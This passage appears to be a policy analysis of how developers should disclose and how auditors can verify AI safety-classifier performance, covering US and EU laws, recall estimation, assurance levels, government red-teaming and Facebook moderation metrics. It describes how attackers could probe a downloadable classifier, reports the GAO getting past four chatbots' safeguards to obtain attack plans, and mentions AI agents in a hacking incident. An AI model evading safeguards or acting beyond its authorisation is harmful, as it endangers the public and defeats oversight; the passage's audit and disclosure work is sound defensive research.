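The main harm from publishing test items is to the test itself, because developers can train on them. A small public sample lets readers judge the labels, and vetted researchers can see the rest if they agree not to share it. The US Government Accountability Office went further in its testing, withholding its prompts and anonymising the results.

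The classifier's decisions on individual items are more sensitive, because a list of the harmful prompts it missed is a list of working attacks. If the test items are public, publishing only the successes would still let readers find the misses by elimination. These records are among the most valuable evidence an auditor can have, so they should go to auditors and to researchers who can protect them.

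### Known failures and successful attacks

A developer can describe some failures without explaining how to exploit them, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that its child-safety classifier performed worse on images of the youngest children. But disclosing that a filter doesn't read text inside attached pictures would show an attacker how to evade it.

Software companies usually handle such cases through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes later. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has a version of this for outside evaluators of advanced AI models. Developers that sign up to it promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They also can't block or delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.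 This exception covers findings whose release would materially increase the risk, and a developer could claim that about almost any serious jailbreak. Even so, a default deadline is better than letting the developer decide when, or whether, the public finds out.

After the classifier itself, the transcript of a successful attack is the most dangerous item to disclose. Anyone can copy the wording of a universal jailbreak from a transcript, whereas a miss rate only shows how likely an attack is to succeed. The same wording may work on other companies' systems, so it can remain dangerous after one developer has fixed the flaw. The public can instead see the number of successful attacks, how much effort they took, the general technique and whether the developer has fixed the problem.

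Withholding transcripts hinders research. Because Young kept the detailed attack templates private, outsiders can't easily work out why Qwen3Guard's score dropped so far. Giving the templates to a few vetted researchers would solve most of this problem without making them public.

### The classifier itself

Anyone who can download a classifier can test it on their own traffic, which is better evidence than any published score. An attacker can also test it, without limit or risk of a ban. If a classifier catches 99.9% of an attacker's rewordings and each attempt is independent, the attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average to find one that works. On a live service, the 999 failed attempts would trigger flags, but with a private copy the operator would see only the successful one. Attackers who use the classifier's scores to guide each rewording would need far fewer attempts.

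This danger exists only if a live product uses the same classifier, or one similar enough to share its weaknesses. OpenAI limited the danger by releasing gpt-oss-safeguard but not Safety Reasoner, the related model in its own safeguards. For a classifier that guards against weapons, supervised access for auditors is probably better than open release, because one successful attack could do so much harm. A small platform that needs a free spam or harassment filter will usually benefit more from an open classifier.

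### What three legal texts require

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Many companies that sell safety classifiers train no models near that size, so neither law covers them.

Both laws also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Anthropic's weapons classifiers are clearly relevant to that risk, but OpenAI's classifier for child abuse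 images is not, even though OpenAI is a large developer.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including how it uses outsiders to test its safeguards. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This rule is useful because readers of an ordinary model card often can't tell whether a missing figure was dangerous to publish, embarrassing or never measured. But the rule covers only redactions, so a developer doesn't have to explain why it left a figure out of its summary from the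 start.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Both are exempt from public records requests. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. A jailbreak that a tester finds before it causes any harm normally isn't a reportable incident under the act.

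New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of this and will take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the obligations in an earlier version of the act, but the final text doesn't require them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state-backed centre will help review companies' frameworks. It also reports that a similar law in Illinois, also starting in 2027, requires independent audits.

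Officials in other states may eventually see New York's confidential reports too. The act lets the office that runs it share them with other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as the secure channel. Wider sharing would bring in more expert readers but also create more places from which a report could leak.

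The EU gives its regulator much more. The *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its lead drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Each company that signs must give the Commission's AI Office a full report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can allow a short delay if it gets an interim report. The report describes every safety measure and its limitations, and can be redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

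| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is enforceable |
| For the public | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | High-level summaries, where needed |
| For authorities only | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | The same | Full model report, incident reports, detailed records on request |
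| Classifier error rates | No specific duty | No specific duty, but the state office can add some | No specific duty, but relevant test results go to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Do these texts cover classifier error rates?

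None of the three requires a company to publish a classifier's recall or false positive rate. In California, a developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested its filters and judged them adequate. New York's law requires a framework that describes the company's methods "in detail", but it doesn't ask for error rates either. It does let the state office consider new publication requirements, so New York could add error rates without passing another law. (The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law for online platforms, does require some error figures for automated moderation.)

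The EU code comes closest, because it names filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. If a company's case for releasing a model depends on such a filter, the company must test the filter under attack and give the AI Office all the results relevant to understanding the risk. This would be hard to do without revealing recall or a similar measure.

The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are enough to see what the test looked like, but too few to verify the company's error rate. If a classifier missed 10% of attacks, five randomly chosen attacks would include no miss 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

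The false positive rate is the bigger gap. A filter that blocks too many chemists isn't a catastrophic or systemic risk, so none of the three texts imposes a duty aimed at it. The EU code mentions reducing biological risks without unduly limiting beneficial research, but only in its introductory principles. Regulators could therefore receive a high recall figure without learning how many legitimate users the filter stops.

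### What does a false statement cost?

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Only large developers face a penalty, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

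The exception would probably protect an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's description of its overall refusal rate as a rate for harmless queries. It may also protect some of the practices that inflate scores. A company that tuned the threshold separately for each test set could argue that its figures were accurate and that others in the industry do the same. An attorney general could reply that the figures were still misleading about the product, but that would be harder to argue if the company had stated its method next to the score.

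New York's ban and exception are almost identical. Its law also sets a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in a company's registration, but the registration covers ownership and contact details, not safety results.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out fines under the AI Act, including for companies that give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, and that it can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. The provision on misleading information applies to what a company tells the Commission, so it doesn't directly cover a false score in an advertisement.

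General consumer law may cover such a score, including one from a small classifier company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents at another company. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation under its Unfair Competition Law. That is much less than SB 53's maximum, but 400 violations would total $1 million. The case isn't about classifier scores and the court hasn't ruled, but it shows that a state can challenge safety claims without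 an AI-specific law.

### A workable scheme

The table below combines the positions described above into a scheme that no law or organisation has adopted. Each column adds to the one on its left. The scheme borrows California's rule on redactions, so a developer that withholds information would state what kind it is and why. For a classifier whose failure could kill many people, the developer would move the riskier details one column to the right.

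| Detail | Everyone | Customers and vetted researchers | Regulators and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rates | Recall and false positive rate in the deployed configuration | Rates on traffic like the customer's | Data behind the rates |
| Results by kind of harm and population | Rates and sample sizes | Finer categories | All categories |
| Results by language and disguise | Broad groups at once, exact rates after time for a fix | Exact rates at once | Results for each attack method |
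| Threshold | How the developer chose it | The number, if they run the classifier | The number and a log of changes |
| Test items | A small sample, where legal | The rest, under an agreement not to share or train on them | All items, or supervised access if the data is illegal to hold |
| Decisions on each item | Totals only | Records for vetted researchers who can protect them | All records and scores |
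| Known failures | General description, with details after a fixed deadline | Early warning and advice on precautions | Full details at once |
| Successful attacks | Number, effort, general technique and state of the fix | Transcripts for vetted researchers only | All transcripts |
| The classifier | Download, if misuse of a copy would do little harm | Test access with a limit on attempts | Supervised access to the deployed version |

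## What can an auditor check that a reader of a report cannot?

A reader can check whether the figures in a report are consistent with one another, but checking whether they describe the product people use requires access inside the company. For example, an invented chat service handled 10 million messages in October, about 1,000 of which asked for help with weapons. The company says its classifier catches at least 90% of such messages, and it has let an auditor in to check.

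### Fixing the claim

The auditor and the company first write down exactly what the audit will test, which is also the first item on OpenAI's list for outside evaluators. "Our filter catches 90% of harmful messages" is too vague to test. A testable version is "In October, the classifier in our chat product flagged at least 90% of the messages that broke our weapons policy and at most 0.1% of the others."

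*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors set the measures and criteria themselves, because a company could propose a claim that it already knows will pass. The proposal covers whole companies at the forefront of AI, but much of it applies to a single classifier. The paper also warns that an audit can be wrong about the risk even if it is right about what it examined. For example, the filter in the public chat product may work well while a version built for one business customer has a weaker filter or none. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every product that uses the main model, with the filters on each, even if the audit covers only one product.

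### Is the tested classifier the deployed one?

A company can change its safeguards without changing the main model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and their examples include relaxing a filter's threshold, swapping in another classifier, and changing the rules for some users or at certain times of day. A related problem is auditing a staging copy, which engineers use for trials, and assuming the live system is the same.

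An auditor with inside access can take 10,000 messages from the live logs, with the score and decision recorded for each, and run them through the copy of the classifier under audit. Different scores would show that the classifier has changed, and the same scores with different decisions would suggest a different threshold. Because the company might have altered the logs, the auditor should also send test messages from ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise. If one account in twenty had a weaker filter, a random sample of 59 accounts would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

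This check goes out of date quickly, because an engineer can change a threshold in minutes. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. For a classifier, that would require automatically monitoring the version and threshold after the auditor leaves.

### Fresh messages, labelled blind

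Next, the auditor samples live messages that arrived after the company froze the version being tested. The company can't have trained that version on them, and the auditor chooses which ones to examine. The White House budget office similarly tells US agencies to run independent evaluations on data the vendor can't access, according to guidance cited in Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

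Results on real traffic can differ from results on test prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card reports how often the model followed OpenAI's policy on requests related to cyberattacks. On synthetic prompts, compliance with the policy rose slightly, from 97.3% for the previous model to 97.5% for GPT-5.5. On prompts from real use, it fell from 96.4% to 92.8%, so the failure rate doubled. A developer that published only the synthetic result would have reported an improvement. These figures measure the model's own behaviour without the classifiers, and OpenAI chose difficult cases, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

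Reviewers then label the sample under the company's written policy, without seeing the classifier's score or decision. The auditor mixes flagged and unflagged messages, because reviewers who knew a batch had passed the filter would expect to find no violations in it. Two people label each difficult message separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

The messages are private, which limits who can do this work and where. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, under a confidentiality agreement.

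### Estimating the misses

In October, the classifier flagged 10,900 messages. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each can label them all in about 60 hours. They find 900 harmful messages and 10,000 false alarms, which gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of about 8%.

Recall is much harder to measure, because it also depends on the harmful messages that the classifier let through. Suppose that there are 100 of these, so the true recall is 90%. The auditor doesn't know this and has to look for them among nearly 10 million unflagged messages. If the auditor picks *n* of those at random, the chance of finding at least one miss is

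1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 300,000. One person spending 20 seconds on each item would need about ten months of full-time work, and would find only three misses on average. If the sample contained three, the 95% confidence interval for the total would run from about 20 to 290 misses, which corresponds to recall between 76% and 98%.

Labelling errors make this worse. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful, the 300,000 labels will include about 300 false alarms and three real misses, so someone has to recheck every apparent miss.

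The classifier's scores let an auditor search for misses much faster, because many misses score just below the threshold. Suppose that 80 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores. The auditor can label a random sample of 1,000 of those 10,000 messages in less than six hours.

| Where the auditor looks | Messages labelled | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|
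| All unflagged messages | 300,000 | 3 |
| All unflagged messages | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| The 10,000 with the highest scores | 1,000 | 8 |

An auditor searching for harmful messages that the classifier missed needs the private messages and the scores of those that passed. Users see neither, and an outsider who sends test prompts learns only whether each one got through. The company could run the search itself and publish the result, but readers would have to trust that it had ranked every message and reported every miss.

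The auditor still has to sample the lower scores. A low score on a harmful message means the classifier was confident and wrong, perhaps because someone disguised the message in a way it doesn't detect. Suppose a new jailbreak adds 400 harmful messages, all with low scores. True recall drops to 900 of 1,400, or 64%. An auditor who sampled only the top 10,000 would still find about eight misses in 1,000 labels, estimate 80 in total, and report a recall of 92%.

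To combine the samples, the auditor scales up each one:

estimated misses = sum over the bands of (messages in the band × misses found ÷ messages labelled)

Each miss in the top band therefore counts as 10. If the auditor also labels 30,000 of the lower-scoring messages, each miss there counts as about 333. If the auditor finds none, the estimate stays at 80 misses and 92% recall, but a single miss raises it to about 413 misses and lowers recall to 69%. A sample of 30,000 would have about a 72% chance of containing at least one of the misses in the jailbreak example, so it is useful for detecting misses but poor for estimating how many there are. Even if the auditor finds none, the lower band could still contain up to about 1,000 misses, and 1,000 would reduce recall to 45%.

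A claim of 90% recall is therefore much easier to disprove than to confirm. If an auditor found 30 misses among 1,000 labels in the top band, that band would contain an estimated 300 misses, and recall could be at most about 75%. If the top band instead contained about 80 misses, the auditor could confirm the claim only by showing that there are no more than 20 elsewhere, which would take about 1.5 million labels with no misses among them.

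An auditor can narrow the gap by sampling more heavily where other evidence suggests there are misses. A second classifier from another developer may recognise disguises that the first one doesn't, so the auditor can take a larger sample of the messages that only the second one flags. The auditor can also sample more of the messages that users reported. The calculation still works if every message has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance.

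### Attacks under a stated budget

October's traffic contains only the attacks that people tried that month, so the auditor also needs testers who try to get past the classifier. The auditor has to report the testers' budget.

An audit's result can depend on how much time the testers have. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards took six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI. With a five-hour limit, the same experts would probably have reported finding no universal jailbreak.

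Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence than it sounds. If testers find attacks at a steady average rate and 100 hours produce none, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below three per 100 hours, or one every 33 hours. That is little comfort against a team willing to spend 1,000 hours. (The steady rate is itself a generous assumption, since testers get better as they learn about the system.)

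In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Readers can't learn much from that figure without knowing what the searches did. An auditor could read the search records to see which kinds of attack the software tried, how many worked, and whether it kept repeating nearly the same idea.

The auditor should run the attacks twice, first with only an ordinary user's access and then with the classifier's scores and design documents as well. The first round is closer to the attacks the product faces today. The second should find more weaknesses per hour, including some that a patient outsider would eventually discover.

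### Were the known failures mended?

A company usually has a list of classifier failures that users, staff and earlier testers have reported. The auditor picks some at random and replays them on the live classifier to check whether they have been fixed. The auditor also tries new variants, because a developer can block the original wording by adding that exact text to a blocklist. Then the auditor measures the false positive rate again, because a crude fix may also block legitimate users.

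OpenAI promises to do much of this for GPT-5.6 by reproducing reported jailbreaks, fixing them and testing again. The GPT-5.5 case shows why an outsider should confirm that work. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the six-hour attack, but the version it gave the UK institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. It also reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external testing, but doesn't say how many there were. That is good evidence about those attacks, but it doesn't replace the institute's unfinished check, because another six hours of testing might find a new jailbreak.

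### How much does an auditor still take on trust?

Few audits would include all of these steps, and two audits of the same classifier could justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. The estimates below are theirs from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

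| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off, and an overview of the safeguards | The company's documents match what it does, and it is hiding nothing | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | The system with any safeguard removed, samples of test logs, incident records, and staff from several departments | The unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
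| AAL-3, high | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring over several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat, and the encryption has no unknown flaw | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

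In an AAL-1 audit, which takes a few weeks to a few months, the auditor can run attacks with and without the classifier. But the auditor mostly has to take the company's word that the tested settings are the ones in use, so a company that had quietly relaxed the classifier's threshold for customers could pass.

An AAL-2 audit would catch many of the practices that inflate published scores. Auditors verify that the audited models are the deployed ones and rerun a sample of the company's tests. If a company tested its classifier on ten public sets and published only the best three results, the logs would probably show it. However, the typical access Brundage and colleagues list for this level doesn't include users' live messages, so an auditor who wanted to estimate how much the classifier misses would have to negotiate separately for that access.

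The two highest levels are for readers who suspect deliberate deception. AAL-3 auditors would see a change in the threshold when it happened, and could examine anything they wanted. AAL-4 borrows methods used to verify arms treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That division seems reasonable for weapons classifiers. For a small company that sells a spam or harassment filter, even AAL-1 could cost more than the product earns, and its customers would do better to test the filter on their own traffic.

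An auditor can also learn more than a reader can from what a company withholds. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The auditor knows what it asked for and what reason the company gave, so the refusal is much better evidence than a number missing from a model card.

Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more demand for audits. But the column on what auditors must take on trust works against that interest, because it shows clients the limits of what they would be paying for.

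### Testing with the developer's help

Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom have had unusually deep access to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of voluntary work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued to find weaknesses afterwards.

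Anthropic gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that weren't yet in use
- versions of the model ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
- the design of the safeguards, the detailed content policy and a list of known vulnerabilities
- the classifiers' scores as the testers worked

The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected versions first and then adapt it to each layer of defence. They could tell from the scores whether a change had brought them closer to success. During critical periods, the two sides were in touch every day. Most of this goes beyond the access typical of AAL-1.

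The testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says that it patched one group of vulnerabilities and that another discovery led it to redesign its safeguards instead of blocking a single attack. For the most recent universal jailbreak, it says only that it was using the finding to improve its safeguards, so an auditor checking whether failures had been fixed would treat that jailbreak as unresolved.

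A company has little reason to invent such failures, so the account is believable. But it omits the number of attempts, the hours spent, and the recall and false positive rate before and after the fixes, so a reader learns that the classifiers improved but not how good they became. The US government's statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that the testing led to security improvements and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The testing therefore gave the institutes far better evidence than it gave the public.

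Developers often control what outside testers may publish. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared the arrangements at eight developers. OpenAI's outside testers could publish freely about GPT-5 after its release if they tested the released model. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything they learned before release, and OpenAI had the final say on what appeared in its system card. Google DeepMind didn't name the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

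Outside testers also had little time with the models before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access any of them had was two to three weeks for GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either period is enough for an AAL-1 audit but not for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's pre-release testing in May 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements.

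### Testing without the developers' knowledge

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators encountered safeguards on all four, such as refusals, but got past them every time and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

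GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable after consulting experts and visiting sites, though IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and an attack date on which no event was scheduled. GAO also acknowledged that many of the details were already on the internet, as CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports, but said the chatbots had cut work that could have taken weeks or months down to hours.

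| | Government institutes and Anthropic | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer know? | Yes | No |
| What did they test? | Prototypes and later versions, with and without protection | The products that customers could use at the time |
| Could they see classifier scores? | Yes | No |
| How long did it take? | About a year of continuing work | Less than 12 hours per chatbot |
| Who published the findings? | Anthropic | GAO |
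| What could the public learn? | General kinds of weakness and some fixes | That the safeguards of all four chatbots had failed |

GAO's investigators covertly used the same products as everyone else, so there is no question of whether the tested version was the deployed one. A developer also can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about. But GAO could see only what appeared on screen. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible, according to IBTimes UK. An auditor with access to the companies' logs could probably have found out the same day. A test from outside also can't reliably show whether a classifier or the chat model let a request through.

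The tests don't support any error rate or ranking. GAO agreed with Anthropic that they captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and didn't allow comparisons between the chatbots. Each chatbot had one test, and the scenarios differed. One success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. But one success per product is enough to disprove a claim that its safeguards reliably stop such requests.

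FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes the companies' replies, all of which said their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't compared its investigators with people working without AI, so nobody could say how much the chatbots had helped. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. Anthropic's objection is a good one against any claim about added danger, but it is a weaker defence of the safeguards, which are supposed to block these requests whether or not the answers are available elsewhere.

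Anthropic also told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings. In a letter quoted by Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO withheld its prompts and methods, which protects the public, but a developer can't easily fix a failure it can't reproduce. There is therefore a strong case for giving each company the records of tests on its own models in confidence.

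Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators, who had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack.

OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and found that it generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that had led to them. Three out of 325 is less than 1%, yet GAO still obtained material it considered usable. A few bad answers may be enough, and a person can also assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable, so a low error rate per message doesn't show that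 a whole conversation is safe.

The replay is also an easier test than the original, because a fixed list of old requests can't adapt to the new model's refusals.

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, replied that it applies different moderation to different accounts and that GAO's paid US accounts are lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, a free or foreign user might have faced stricter filters. An auditor would have to test each type of account separately, and a single recall figure for Grok would be incomplete without the types of account it covers.

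## What happened when platforms published moderation figures and were then audited?

Social media platforms have the longest public record of self-reporting and outside audit. Facebook published its first enforcement report in May 2018, and the accounting firm EY examined its figures for the end of 2021. EU law now requires the largest platforms to publish error rates and undergo an independent audit every year. The platforms' classifiers do much the same job as a chatbot's safety classifiers, although users also report posts and human moderators make some of the decisions.

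### The proactive rate

Meta's *Proactive rate* describes a measure that Facebook's parent company uses as an indicator of how well it detects violations:

proactive rate = items the company acted on before any user reported them ÷ all items it acted on

Both numbers in this fraction include only content that the company acted on, so a hateful post that stays up isn't counted.

Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts in a month. The company removes 388 that its classifier found and 12 more that users reported. Its proactive rate is 388 ÷ 400, or 97%. But the classifier's recall is 388 ÷ 10,000, or 3.9%, and 9,600 posts stay up.

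The proactive rate can fall when moderation improves. If the company removed 400 user-reported posts instead of 12, it would remove nearly twice as many hateful posts overall, but its proactive rate would drop to 49%. Ignoring all user reports would raise the rate to 100%.

Changes at Facebook seem to have made its moderation technology look more successful in public statistics than it was. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed tens of thousands of pages of internal research. In a report carried in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, the Wall Street Journal wrote that, according to internal documents, Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints.

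The same documents contain staff estimates of how much hate speech the automated systems removed. The table compares them with the figure Facebook was publishing.

| Figure | Result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Published proactive rate for hate speech, 2021 | Over 97% | Hate speech that Facebook removed |
| Estimate by a senior engineer, mid-2019 | 2% | Views of hate speech |
| Estimate by another team, March 2021 | 3–5% | Views of hate speech |
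| The same team's estimate for violence and incitement | 0.6% | All content that broke the policy |

The published figure and the internal ones can all be correct because they have different denominators. The internal estimates are much closer to recall, which is what most readers would want to know. The engineer thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term. According to one study quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, Facebook got these results "despite being the best in the world at it".

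Facebook denied misrepresenting its progress. In Rosen (2021), *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, the company's vice-president for integrity explains that it sets a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would remove posts by people who describe or condemn hate speech. Facebook instead shows posts that score below the threshold to fewer people. The internal estimates count only removals, so they understate what the classifiers achieved. But according to the Journal's report, Facebook did not punish the accounts behind posts that it only showed to fewer people.

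Rosen also acknowledges that the proactive rate doesn't measure what the company misses, and Meta's definition of the rate includes a similar warning. The definition also counts a violating post as found proactively if a reviewer finds it after a user reports the whole Page, unless someone had also reported the post itself.

### Prevalence

Rosen wanted readers to judge Facebook by prevalence instead:

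prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

In 2021 the prevalence of hate speech was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, having fallen by almost half over three quarters of reporting. Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate because every hateful post that people see raises it, whether or not anyone reports the post. It also gives more weight to posts that more people see.

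Prevalence still doesn't measure how good the classifier is. Two platforms with a million views each could both have a prevalence of about 0.05%, even if one classifier stops half of the hateful views and the other stops 2%. For example, the first platform might have had 1,000 views of hate speech without moderation, of which its classifier prevented 500. The second might have had 510, of which its classifier prevented 10, so both would be left with 500.

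A low percentage can also mean a large number of views, since even 0.05% of an enormous total is a great many. In November 2020, the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against hate, estimated that Facebook's daily users saw more than half a trillion posts containing hate speech a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*). The group published the estimate to push Facebook into doing more. Some groups of users presumably see far more hate speech than the average.

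To estimate prevalence, Meta draws a sample of views and has at least two people label each item, with a third to settle disagreements. An outside auditor would use much the same method, but Meta's reviewers apply Meta's policy under Meta's supervision. A change in how they work can change the result. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, to better reviewer training and workflows. It seems more likely that the earlier figure was too low than that the new one is too high.

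If a company changes its policy so that some posts no longer count as violations, the reported prevalence of violations can stay level or fall while users see more of those posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would wait for user reports before acting on less serious violations, and changed how it assesses hate speech. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the stable figures Meta published afterwards probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms.

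Meta has also said it will use AI to help measure prevalence, which could allow much larger samples. However, if the measuring model misses the same violating posts as the classifier that removes posts, the prevalence figure will not count them. Human reviewers would have to keep relabelling part of the sample to detect this.

### What EY certified

EY's opinion is part of Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). It covers the enforcement figures for Facebook and Instagram from October to December 2021. For hate speech on Facebook, these were:

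- 17.4 million items that Meta acted on
- a proactive rate of 95.9%
- a prevalence of 0.02% to 0.03%
- 769,800 items whose removal or restriction users appealed
- 293,000 items that Meta restored

EY concluded that Meta's internal controls over the process were suitably designed under the COSO framework, which companies also use for financial reporting. It also found that Meta had calculated the figures in line with its own stated criteria, so they were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

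Sarang, writing for Meta in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, says that EY had full access to the data and documents it needed and to dozens of employees. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned the people responsible. An outsider with only the published report can't do any of this, and the audit gives good reason to believe that Meta didn't invent the numbers or add them up wrongly.

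But EY expressly gave no opinion on Meta's policies, on how Meta identified, labelled and acted on violating content, or on the appendix in which Meta describes its methods. In the example of the 10,000 hateful posts, an auditor with this remit would confirm that the company removed 400 posts, 388 of them before anyone reported them, for a proactive rate of 97%, but would not examine the 9,600 posts that stayed up.

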